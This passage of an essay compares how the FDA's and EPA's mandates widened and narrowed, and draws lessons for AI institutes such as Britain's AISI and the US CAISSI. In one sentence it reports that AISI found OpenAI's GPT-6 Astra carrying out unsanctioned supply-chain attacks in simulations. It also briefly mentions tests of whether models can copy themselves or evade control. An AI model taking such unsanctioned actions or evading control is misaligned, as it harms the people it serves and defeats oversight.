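# Mission creep and mandate narrowing in regulatory agencies, and their lessons for AI institutes

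## What a mandate is, and what counts as widening or narrowing it

A public agency's mandate, or remit, is the set of tasks it exists to carry out. A legislature, minister or president usually sets the mandate, and the agency then restates it for the public in a mission statement. Most mandates change over time. Legislatures add tasks, courts and presidents take tasks away, and officials move into neighbouring work or let old work lapse. Many of these changes involve the design question of whether a technical agency, one whose value rests on specialist knowledge, does better with a broad remit or a narrow one.

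Broad and narrow mandates both have costs. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews the research on how governments organise regulators. An agency with several missions can share information between them and avoid the duplicate work and turf wars that arise between separate agencies. But its staff face priority goal ambiguity, which is the room for interpretation in deciding which of several goals comes first. Staff who are unsure which goal matters most spend time working it out and find it harder to connect their effort to a result.

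Governments now face this choice with AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is only three years old, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, already propose that it help build a domestic industry of firms that check AI systems. They concede that this would take a political decision to widen its mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) makes the more sweeping complaint that the institutes watch only frontier models (the most capable ones), for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse, loss of control and election interference, so the AI systems already in use across the Global South fall outside all of their mandates.

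The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its researchers test leading models before and after release to learn, for instance, how much a model can help with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it can copy itself or evade control. They inform British and allied policymakers and work with the companies on fixes. The American equivalent sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons,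 and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Most such bodies cannot compel anyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer; eleven had an evaluation body, and only the European Union's AI Office could act on what it found. AISI sees new models because companies agree to show them. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked the companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days.

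### Four layers of a mandate

An agency's mandate has at least four layers, and they often do not match.

A mandate rests on a founding law or order. If it is a statute, only the legislature can change its words, which gives the agency some protection. AISI's mandate rests on a government decision instead. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute has no statutory mandate, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a weakness because a political decision has already been enough to change the institute's scope.

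Later instructions then accumulate, such as amendments, executive orders, ministerial letters and budget conditions. They can shape an agency's remit indirectly by giving related work to another body. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order issued in June, had this effect. President Trump called for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". He gave NIST, CAISSI's parent, a consulting role. Developers may choose to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and Trump specified that this section of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

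Outsiders read the published mission more often than any other layer of a mandate, and officials can rewrite it without a vote. Two official descriptions of the same office can differ in emphasis. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the American centre's focus areas, starting with the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the US economy, while the centre's mission page starts with testing and collaborative research.

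The last thing to examine is the work that staff actually do. The US Forest Service's legal duties include protecting wildlife, soil and water as well as producing timber and providing for grazing and mining. Carrigan and Poole describe how the service traditionally put timber first, a priority that the list of duties doesn't show, and how it kept scattered rangers to that priority through hiring, training and frequent rotation. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that some AI institutes' stated goals may also differ from their visible actions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives examples of its research areas ranging from cyber misuse to human influence and the resilience of society. Its output around the start of October 2026 leaned towards cyber risk and the conduct of AI agents. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain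 attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and described security changes to its own testing. A few weeks of posts are weak evidence of its priorities, and a full count of projects, staff and spending would be stronger.

### Subjects and functions

A regulator gains *subject breadth* when it covers more kinds of harm or product, as when a town health inspector who checks restaurants takes on swimming pools and tattoo parlours. It gains *functional breadth* when it does more kinds of work, as when an inspector who checks only restaurants also trains the cooks and runs the campaign that brings diners to town. Swimming pools add to the inspector's workload, but the campaign also conflicts with the inspections, because closing a dirty restaurant is bad publicity.

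An agency's mandate can be broad in the subjects it regulates or in the functions it performs, so calling an agency "too broad" is unclear unless the critic specifies which. The US Environmental Protection Agency covers several subjects, including air pollution, water pollution and solid waste. The Bureau of Land Management has several functions, since it leases public land to oil and gas companies and also regulates their production there. Carrigan and Poole found clearer evidence that performance suffers when an agency combines regulation with another function than when it runs several regulatory programmes, though research on the latter is still limited.

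The two best-known AI institutes differ more in function than in subject. AISI mainly does research, tests models, gives advice and awards grants. CAISI tests models too, but it also helps industry develop voluntary standards, assesses foreign systems and tracks international competition. It also represents American interests abroad against regulation that NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary", which is closer to promotion than to inspection.

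The breadth of an agency's subject also depends on what is counted. Carrigan and Poole distinguish between agencies organised around a problem, an industry or a task. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with one problem, hazardous products, across a great many industries, while Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority oversees one industry. Each remit is narrow by one measure and wide by another. An AI institute is organised around a technology, and the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task. A remit limited to frontier models can therefore still cover biology, computer security, fraud and elections.

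### Creep, expansion and narrowing

*Expansion by law* is the growth of a mandate when the legislature assigns new tasks. The US Social Security Administration began by paying benefits. Congress later assigned it the evaluation of disability claims, and staff who had served the public had to take a more adversarial stance towards applicants. *Mission creep* is the growth of a body's work beyond its original purpose without a new law requiring it. *Mandate narrowing* is the removal of subjects or functions from a mandate by law, court ruling, budget, reorganisation or a decision of the agency's leaders.

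"Mission creep" is mostly a critic's term, and advocacy groups tend to build the criticism into the definition. Paragon Health Institute's *Mission Creep*, a glossary entry from an American health-policy group, defines it as expansion beyond a programme's original focus, then lists problems attributed to it, including inflated spending and "unjustified acquisition of power". National Taxpayers Union's *"Mission Creep" Leads to Costly Duplication and Ineffectiveness* instead faults agencies that expand "without Congressional or executive approval". Handling disability claims took Social Security far beyond its original focus, so it would be mission creep under Paragon's definition, but not under the taxpayers' group's, because Congress ordered the work.

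The National Taxpayers Union's own example does not fit its definition well either. The group accuses the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of spreading from communicable disease into areas such as diet, alcohol and injuries after "and Prevention" was added to its name in 1992, and cites a report that counted more than 19 other agencies doing overlapping work. It also complains that the CDC's budget grew along with its mission, but Congress votes on that budget. Lawmakers who fund work year after year have in some sense approved it, even if they never wrote it into a statute. The overlap may still be real and wasteful. People who favour growth use different terms, as when Cavanaugh and Camilleri write of widening AISI's mandate and evolving its mission. The neutral definition above leaves open whether a given case of creep was a mistake.

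In Britain, expansion by law is under discussion. The Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). That might leave AISI's own functions largely unchanged. The government's position is unclear. In October 2026 it tabled a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds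 rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, arguing that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone.

### Three hard cases

*A regulator applies an old statute to a new hazard.* Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies in their sample that govern general-purpose AI have mandates older than the technology. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance in 2026 that licensed financial firms should have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. This is not mission creep, because the bank already supervised how those firms manage their suppliers, some of which now sell AI. Its work has grown within the same purpose. Cases are harder to classify the less the new hazard resembles the old ones, because the dispute is then about what the original purpose was. A definition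 cannot settle that, so courts often have to.

*A body gets a new name and does the same work.* In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISSI's present name follows that usage. SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The centre's earlier mission sentence, still on Purdue University's partner page *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, differs from the current one only in the centre's name and in having "AI" where the new text has "SI". NIST also continues familiar work, such as its draft guidance for measuring uplift (the help that a model gives beyond what its user could already do), which is open for comment until February 2027. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according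 to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. None of this widens or narrows a mandate, but a change to the legal definition could, and Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one for Congress.

Britain's renaming is less clear, and observers have read it in opposite ways. An analyst's entry in OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) presents the change from "Safety" to "Security" as a sign of a broader mandate covering both. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* presents it as a narrowing that put bias, discrimination and wider social harms out of scope. Deciding between these readings requires comparing the institute's subjects and functions before and after the change, not just its name.

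*An agency can keep its remit but lose the means to carry it out.* Several scholars whom Carrigan and Poole cite argue that Congress and presidents gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission too little money to do its job properly, though its legal duties stayed the same. Leadership can have a similar effect without a budget cut. When President Reagan made the pro-industry Michael Connolly general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981, the commission's litigation fell almost at once, and it rose just as abruptly when he left. An agency that continues every function at a lower volume has shrunk without narrowing its mandate, but if it stops inspections or lawsuits altogether, its mandate has narrowed in practice, even if the statute is unchanged. This kind of narrowing can be reversed without a new law, as a new general counsel could do by restoring the commission's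 lawsuits.

### Expertise, capture and durability

To say that an agency "does better" with one remit than another, one needs to know at what. Three outcomes recur in the literature.

Expertise is the specialist knowledge and skill that staff bring to their agency's work. Nobody can observe it directly, but outsiders can see how many technical people an agency employs, where they came from, how long they stay and whether other experts use their work. AISI does well on some of these signs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it recruits top technical people at salaries below the private sector's, and that several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. For older agencies, researchers often use performance ratings. Under President George W. Bush, budget examiners scored almost every US federal programme on its purpose and design, planning, management and results. Such scores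 help researchers compare many agencies at once, but they measure expertise only indirectly, since a skilled agency can fail for lack of money or legal power.

Capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its regulator's decisions, towards the industry and away from the public interest. Researchers disagree so much about how to measure it because there is no record of what the public interest is or what an uninfluenced agency would have decided, even though decisions, fees and staff moves between agency and industry are often public. An AI institute that cannot make rules has few formal decisions for industry to influence. Its choices about what to test, what to publish and how severely to word a finding matter more, and it makes most of them out of public view. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* reported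 critics' worry that close relations with industry, however productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

Durability is a body's chance of continuing to exist. A body's functions can survive its abolition, so durability is harder to measure than a clear abolition date suggests. The US Immigration and Naturalization Service had to remove illegal immigrants and also to ease the entry of foreign farm workers. The government eventually disbanded it and moved its missions into the Department of Homeland Security, where the work continued. A change of name can also be mistaken for an abolition. The American AI institute has had three names since its founding, and a researcher who counted each new name as a new agency would record two abolitions, even though most of the staff may have noticed only the new name.

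## How mandates widen: the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell to Americans, and also regulates medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco and most food. It grew out of a chemistry office in the Department of Agriculture that had no power to approve or forbid a product. Congress widened its remit by passing new statutes after disasters and sometimes by moving a task to it from another agency. FDA officials widened it further by reading old legal definitions in new ways, and by building a reputation that helped them when they asked for more power.

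### From checking labels to approving drugs

Harvey Wiley, a chemistry professor from Purdue University, joined the Department of Agriculture in 1883. According to the FDA, he had made his name in sugar chemistry, and between 1887 and 1902 he published a ten-part study of food and its adulteration. In December 1902 he began recruiting volunteers, who became famous as the "poison squad", to eat measured amounts of food preservatives. He also persuaded state chemists, physicians' associations and women's clubs to support a federal law.

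Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879 by the time President Theodore Roosevelt signed one in June 1906. *Part I* of the FDA's history of its own powers credits the final push to *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about filthy meat-packing plants. Congress widened the mandate by passing a law, though Wiley had spent years creating the demand for it. The Act mostly concerned labels. Companies could sell a food or drug without approval, but the label could not be false or misleading, and it had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. If a company broke the rules, the government could seize the goods or prosecute.

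Wiley soon lost some of his authority. He thought most chemical additives unnecessary and often clashed with the Secretary of Agriculture over them. The Secretary set up one board in 1907 to make enforcement policy and another in 1908 to advise on the safety of additives. Wiley's bureau wrote informal standards for many foods, but courts disagreed about how much these counted. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the Act a year later to cover these claims, but only if prosecutors could prove that the manufacturer meant to defraud customers, and the bureau lost several cases over egregious products.

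By the 1930s FDA officials wanted food standards with legal force, a ban on false medical claims, clearer rights to inspect factories, and authority over cosmetics, medical devices and advertising, according to the FDA's *Part II*. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the parties had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but Congress still had not acted. Then a company sold sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, as a liquid made with the poison diethylene glycol. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. No rule had required the company to test it for toxicity.

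Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. The deaths ended the delay and also led Congress to require companies to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it. This changed the FDA's drug work from confiscating bad products to evaluating new ones. In the terms used earlier, the act added a function as well as subjects.

Within two months of the 1938 Act, FDA staff began identifying drugs, including the sulfa drugs, that no label could make safe for patients to take on their own, and decided that these required a doctor's prescription. Industry and health practitioners argued with the FDA over where to draw the line until Congress settled it in the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951, according to the FDA's *Part III*. The FDA was still carrying out the Act's purpose, so this was not mission creep, but it shows how an agency's interpretation of a law can later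 be written into law.

The next big expansion followed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative the FDA had never approved, caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns, mostly abroad. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been holding hearings on the drug industry, and the scandal gave Congress a reason to pass the 1962 amendments that came out of them. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also meant that delay kept a drug off the market. Under the 1938 Act, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, so an overworked reviewer could let a drug through by doing nothing. The FDA's *Part II: 1962 Drug Amendments* notes that the new law required an affirmative decision instead.

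Congress also moved authority over prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to the FDA. Industry had insisted in the 1930s that the FTC regulate advertising, and the dispute helped delay the 1938 Act. In the 1970s, however, Congress took authority over hazardous household substances from the FDA and gave it to the new Consumer Product Safety Commission.

The FDA had regulated medical devices since 1938, but companies did not need its approval to sell them. The agency sometimes got around this by classing a device as a drug. In *United States v. An Article of Drug ... Bacto-Unidisk* (1969), the Supreme Court let it do so for a paper disc that laboratories used to find out which antibiotic would work against a patient's infection. Congress let the FDA require approval for some devices through the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive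 device, had injured many women. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA now sorts devices by risk. Makers of low-risk devices must follow general rules, such as those on registration and labelling. Makers of moderate-risk devices must usually notify the FDA before selling them, and makers of high-risk devices generally need its approval.

Congress expanded the agency's mandate by law in 1938, 1962 and 1976, as it had with the 1906 Act. FDA officials had asked for some of these powers and had begun to improvise others before Congress granted them.

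### Tobacco

For most of the twentieth century, FDA officials said they had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. The FDA's predecessor took this position in 1914, with an exception for tobacco advertised as a treatment. FDA officials repeated it to Congress in 1965 and 1972. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health asked the FDA to regulate cigarettes, arguing that nicotine was addictive and that people smoked to get its effects, but the FDA's commissioner refused.

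In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes after all, on much the same grounds. The 1938 Act defines a drug to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine is addictive, stimulates and calms users, and helps control weight. The FDA argued that manufacturers intended these effects, since anyone could foresee them, people bought tobacco almost entirely to get them, and the companies' own research and conduct showed that they designed cigarettes to deliver effective doses. It concluded that a cigarette was a drug combined with a device for delivering it, and chose to use its powers over devices, which were more flexible.

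The rule focused on children because the FDA had found that 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before age 18. It banned sales to minors and most vending machines, limited most print advertising to black-and-white text, and stopped companies from sponsoring sports and concerts under their brand names. The draft rule drew more than 700,000 comments, the most in the FDA's history.

Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued. A district court accepted that the FDA could regulate tobacco but rejected its limits on advertising. An appeals court then ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and the Supreme Court agreed in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the majority opinion, which is reprinted in LSU Law Center's *Reading a case closely*. Under the 1938 Act, the FDA must ensure that the drugs and devices it allows on the market are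 safe for their intended use. The FDA itself had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that no one could use it safely. O'Connor reasoned that if the Act covered tobacco, the FDA would have to ban it, and that Congress plainly did not want a ban.

O'Connor also noted that Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, knowing that the FDA disclaimed authority over tobacco, and had repeatedly rejected bills to grant it. She added that common sense made it unlikely that Congress had delegated a decision of such economic and political importance without saying so clearly, an idea that courts later developed into a wider limit on agencies. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought it perverse to read the Act as requiring the FDA to ban dangerous products outright. O'Connor replied that the FDA could approve a toxic cancer drug because its benefits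 outweighed its risks for some patients, but the agency had found no such benefit in tobacco.

Whether the 1996 rule was mission creep depends on the purpose of the 1938 Act. Breyer thought the FDA had applied an old law to a product it already covered. The majority thought the FDA had tried to take on a subject that Congress had kept for itself, which would be mission creep. The FDA had spent decades denying that it had authority over tobacco, which makes the majority's view more convincing but doesn't settle whether regulating tobacco was a good idea.

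International Legal Consortium's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes that Congress explicitly gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in 2009, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Act also removed the legal difficulty that had defeated the FDA in court, by requiring it to judge tobacco rules by their benefit to public health instead of by whether cigarettes were safe. Congress ordered the FDA to reissue most of the 1996 rule as well. An agency can therefore lose a claim to authority in court and still supply the text of the law that later grants that authority.

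### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Examples include most newborn screening tests and some genetic tests for cancer. The FDA long maintained that these tests were medical devices, but it chose not to enforce most of its device rules against them. Laboratories answered mainly to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which certifies them and checks their staff, quality controls and results under a separate statute.

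Pressure to change this arrangement grew as the tests became more complex and COVID-19 drew attention to them. In 2022 the Senate added the VALID Act, which would have created a new regulatory system for diagnostic tests, to a larger FDA bill, but Congress dropped it before the bill became law. The FDA proposed its own rule in October 2023 and finalized it in May 2024. The rule added a few words to the regulatory definition of a diagnostic product to make clear that it covered products made by laboratories. The FDA planned to phase in the requirements over about four years.

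A federal district court in Texas struck down the rule on March 31, 2025. The judge held that a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform. The Act's definition of a device lists instruments, machines, implants and other physical things, so he read vaguer words in the list, such as "contrivance", the same way. He also noted that Congress had written a separate law for laboratories, and that its records from 1988, when it revised that law, showed no sign that it expected the FDA to have a role. The FDA did not appeal. The Congressional Research Service explains that the tests will probably face only indirect federal regulation, through the rules for laboratories, unless Congress passes a new law. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, describes the dispute as one of the most contested in food and drug law for decades.

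If the judge was right, this was attempted creep. This case is harder to call than tobacco, though, because the FDA had never said it lacked the authority. Its officials believed the mandate was unchanged and only the enforcement was new. But laboratories had worked for decades without that enforcement, so the rule would have greatly expanded the regulation they faced.

### Why officials claim power or refuse it

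Topel (2023), in *Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State*, offers an economic model of overregulation that doesn't assume, as critics of regulators often do, that officials want more power for its own sake. People who care strongly about a problem, such as pollution, are more likely to work for the agency that fights it, so its staff want more regulation than the public does and write rules accordingly. Judges and politicians know about this bias and try to limit it, but they don't remove all of it, so government regulates too much on average. Topel finds that the excess is largest where oversight is weak and where the problem does the least harm. Bias probably adds less when a product is very harmful, because even an unbiased official would regulate it strictly. He recommends stronger oversight and more precise statutes, which would give courts less reason to defer to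 the agency.

In *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, Bubb and Warren explain the same bias as a president's choice. In their account, an official with strong views will work harder to gather information, so a president may accept some bias to get that effort. He may appoint someone more extreme than himself and have an official closer to his own views review that person's decisions.

These models explain some of the tobacco episode. The FDA made an ambitious claim and the courts stopped it, as one would expect from Topel's model. The decades before 1996 are harder to explain. Officials eager to regulate could have used the same definition of a drug at any time after 1938, but the FDA kept telling Congress that it did not apply to tobacco. Tobacco was also, by the FDA's count, the country's leading cause of preventable death, so it is a poor example of overregulating a minor harm.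 The appointment explanation doesn't fit neatly either. President Clinton publicly backed the tobacco rule, but his predecessor, George H. W. Bush, had appointed David Kessler, the FDA commissioner who pursued it.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a better explanation of the long refusal. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that agency heads usually care more about autonomy than size. They want a task that is clearly theirs, with no rivals or powerful enemies. They may fight hard to protect this "turf", but they often turn down work that differs from what their agency does well or that would create new opponents. One of Wilson's examples was J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of drug enforcement for years.

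Regulating cigarettes was the sort of task that, on Wilson's account, officials would avoid. In 1964 the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA urged Congress not to put smoking products under the FDA's statute, because this might outlaw cigarettes and the public would not accept another Prohibition. According to LSU Law Center's copy of the tobacco opinion, the Consumer Product Safety Commission was also reluctant, and turned down a petition in the 1970s to regulate high-tar cigarettes. A court ordered it to reconsider, but Congress removed its authority over tobacco before it could act. Wilson's argument is less helpful in explaining why the FDA changed its mind in 1996, when the tobacco industry was still a formidable opponent.

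Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explains the FDA's growth by its reputation. The draft introduction to his history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter 2007), starts with its unusual power to keep a product off the market. Most regulators can act against a company only once it is selling something. Because a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, the FDA can influence clinical research, advertising and medical practice with fewer resources than most agencies have. Using this power well earns it a reputation for protecting patients and for scientific accuracy, and companies also learn to fear it. Politicians and doctors then cite the FDA's reputation to support their own plans, which strengthens it further. In the published book, Carpenter treats reputation as a limit on the FDA as well as the main source of its power.

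Before 1996, FDA officials could have feared that overseeing tobacco, a deadly product, would damage the reputation of an agency known for approving safe ones. In 1996, they could have feared that ignoring the leading preventable cause of death would look worse. Because reputation can explain either decision after the fact, a fair test would need evidence of what the FDA's audiences expected at the time. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises much of its history but finds the book less useful for understanding what motivates regulators.

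In *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, Maor (2010) developed a more specific version of the theory, about when a regulator will announce that it has authority over a new technology. He predicted that this is most likely when the regulator's reputation is at stake, and named two situations that put it at stake: new information emerges about how serious the harm could be, or a rival regulator formalises its own authority or fails to do so when it officially should. Maor found support for this in the history of the FDA's claims over gene therapy, human tissue transplants, human cloning and laboratory-developed tests.

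That prediction may not hold for tobacco. In January 1964 the Surgeon General published a report linking smoking to cancer and a higher death rate. Seven days later the FTC proposed a rule to require health warnings on cigarettes. The FDA now had serious new information and a rival agency preparing to regulate, but it still said that it had no authority. This suggests that the influence of a large and politically powerful industry can outweigh both pressures, though it doesn't refute Maor, whose theory is about new technologies.

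The 2024 rule on laboratory tests offers a partial check on Maor's theory, since it came after his article. The pandemic brought new attention to the tests, as he would expect. But the FDA had claimed authority over them long before, and his theory is about when an agency announces a claim, which may be years before it enforces one. The failure of the VALID Act probably explains more about the timing, because the FDA proposed its own rule the following year. Wilson's argument fits the long period of restraint, when the FDA maintained its claim to authority without regulating thousands of laboratories. A new administration was in charge by the time the FDA let the 2025 court defeat stand, and that change may explain the decision better than any theory about the motives of career staff.

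### Food and drugs in one agency

Wiley thought that bad food was a greater danger to the public than bad drugs, and his bureau gave food most of its attention. After he resigned in 1912, the bureau put more effort into drugs, and the laws of 1938 and 1962 gave the FDA much stronger powers over drugs than it had over most food. A company needs permission to sell a new drug but not a new kind of biscuit. Congress required approval for food additives in 1958, but it exempted ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, and for decades companies could make that judgement themselves without telling the FDA. Drug companies have also paid fees towards drug reviews since 1992, while the food programme depends mainly on money from Congress.

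The food programme's problems became a public issue in 2022. Contamination concerns and shortages of infant formula had alarmed parents, Congress had been holding hearings, and a Politico investigation in April described the agency as failing to protect the food supply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Independent Evaluation of Its Food Safety Programs*, the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, asked the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a body that Congress created to support the FDA's work, to convene an independent panel. In December, the panel reported many weaknesses in the programme's culture, leadership structure, resources and legal powers.

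Part of the trouble was that no single office ran the programme. Food Safety Magazine's *Independent Review Guides a "New Vision" for FDA Human Foods Program* reports that the panel had to examine a centre for food safety, a separate office for food policy and response, and parts of the FDA's inspection force. The panel proposed several solutions, including splitting the FDA into a food agency and a drug agency. The FDA chose a smaller change and, in October 2024, brought most of its food work together in a Human Foods Program under one deputy commissioner, Jim Jones.

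The evidence supports giving food a clear leader more strongly than it supports taking food out of the FDA. The drug programme acquired stronger powers, steadier funding and much of the reputation that Carpenter describes, which suggests that the FDA neglected food because it was also responsible for drugs. But the panel did not examine the drug programme, and several of the weaknesses it found have other possible causes. A separate food agency would still need Congress to give it money and authority, and it could divide its own staff among competing offices just as badly. Its head, however, would not also be responsible for cancer drugs and vaccines.

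The FDA had little time to test the new structure before Jones resigned in February 2025, after the Trump administration dismissed 89 people from the programme. In March the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to consider ending companies' freedom to judge for themselves that an ingredient is safe. A month later the FDA asked food companies to stop using six petroleum-based dyes by the end of 2026. It relied on their cooperation, whereas a company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug.

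## How mandates narrow: the Environmental Protection Agency and the appeal to a core mission

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution of air, water and land. Since 1970, Congress has given it far more responsibilities than it has taken away. But presidents, judges and the agency's own leaders have narrowed its work several times, mostly without changing the wording of any statute. Supporters of such changes often say that an agency should return to its core mission, the task they consider its main reason to exist.

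### Ways to narrow a mandate

Congress can repeal the law behind a task. In 2022 it gave the EPA $27 billion to finance clean-energy projects, and in 2025 it repealed the section of law that created the programme. Repeal is the most lasting method because only another act of Congress can restore the task, but it is hard to get a repeal through both chambers.

A spending rider is easier to pass because Congress attaches it to a budget law it needs to pass anyway. The rider forbids an agency to spend money on a particular activity, so the agency keeps its legal power but cannot pay anyone to use it. From 2009 on, for example, Congress used riders to stop the EPA from requiring permits for greenhouse gases from livestock. A rider usually expires with its budget law, so its supporters have to renew it. Congress can also withhold money. The Noise Control Act of 1972 is still law, but the EPA's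 noise office lost its funding in the early 1980s and the agency has done little about noise since.

Judges narrow a mandate by ruling that a statute gives the agency less authority than it thought. They can do this only when someone sues. The agency can't undo such a ruling by itself, but Congress can write a clearer law, as it did when it gave the FDA authority over tobacco.

Presidents and their appointees can move faster by closing or merging offices, cutting staff, or adopting a narrower reading of the law. A later administration can reverse all of these changes, but replacing experienced scientists may take years. If a court agrees that the narrow reading is the only correct one, later administrations have to follow it too.

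### An agency made from parts of others

President Nixon created the EPA in 1970 under a law that let presidents reorganise the government unless Congress objected. He gave it the Interior Department's water pollution staff and most of the health department's work on air pollution and solid waste. It also took over the Department of Agriculture's pesticide registration, the FDA's job of setting limits on pesticide residues in food, and the Atomic Energy Commission's responsibility for some radiation standards. Nixon argued that separate agencies could not deal well with pollution that moves between air, water and soil. A power station that filters sulphur out of its smoke, for example, may produce sludge that pollutes the ground.

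Congress instead passed separate statutes for air (1970), water pollution (1972), drinking water (1974), toxic chemicals and hazardous waste (both 1976) and abandoned waste sites (1980). The agency's laws also set different tests, so the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards but must weigh risks against benefits when it registers a pesticide. Separate offices, with their own specialists, grew up around the statutes, and Congress never passed a general founding law that ranked their goals. The EPA therefore built up expertise in each subject but had little legal guidance on which should come first.

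### The cuts of 1981 to 1983

In 1981 President Reagan chose Anne Gorsuch, a Colorado lawyer and state legislator who wanted a smaller agency, to run the EPA. Its workforce fell from about 13,000 in 1980 to under 11,000 in 1983, even though Congress had just added to its duties by passing the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites. Gorsuch cut the research budget. She also broke up the enforcement office and divided its lawyers among the programmes, and the EPA sent far fewer cases to the Justice Department.

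Reagan instructed Gorsuch to withhold Superfund documents from the House of Representatives, which held her in contempt in December 1982. She resigned in March 1983. Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator, and by the late 1980s the EPA had more staff than in 1980. Noise was almost the only area of responsibility it had lost. The cuts had reduced its capacity to do its work, and new leadership was enough to begin restoring that capacity, although some experienced staff had left for good.

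### Staff rank the risks

In 1986 the EPA's administrator asked some 75 of the agency's managers and experts to compare the problems it dealt with. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, published in February 1987, divided environmental hazards into 31 problems. Four groups ranked these by different kinds of harm: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and damage to things such as crops and buildings. They ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, without considering the cost of reducing it.

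The experts' risk rankings did not match the agency's efforts. They rated indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, global warming and the thinning of the ozone layer as relatively high risks that received little attention. They gave hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks medium or low ratings, though the EPA spent heavily on them. After comparing their rankings with opinion polls, the experts concluded that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than estimated risk.

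The experts relied heavily on judgement because they had little data, and a low rank could also mean that an existing programme was working. Still, the exercise is good evidence that the agency's staff knew it was neglecting serious problems. Its statutes were partly the reason. Congress had written detailed waste laws after public alarm over places such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. The EPA had little authority over indoor air, and other agencies were mainly responsible for dangers at work and in consumer products, which also ranked high. Dropping subjects from the EPA's mandate could have fixed this only if Congress had dropped the low-risk ones, which were often the ones voters cared about most.

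### Greenhouse gases and the major questions doctrine

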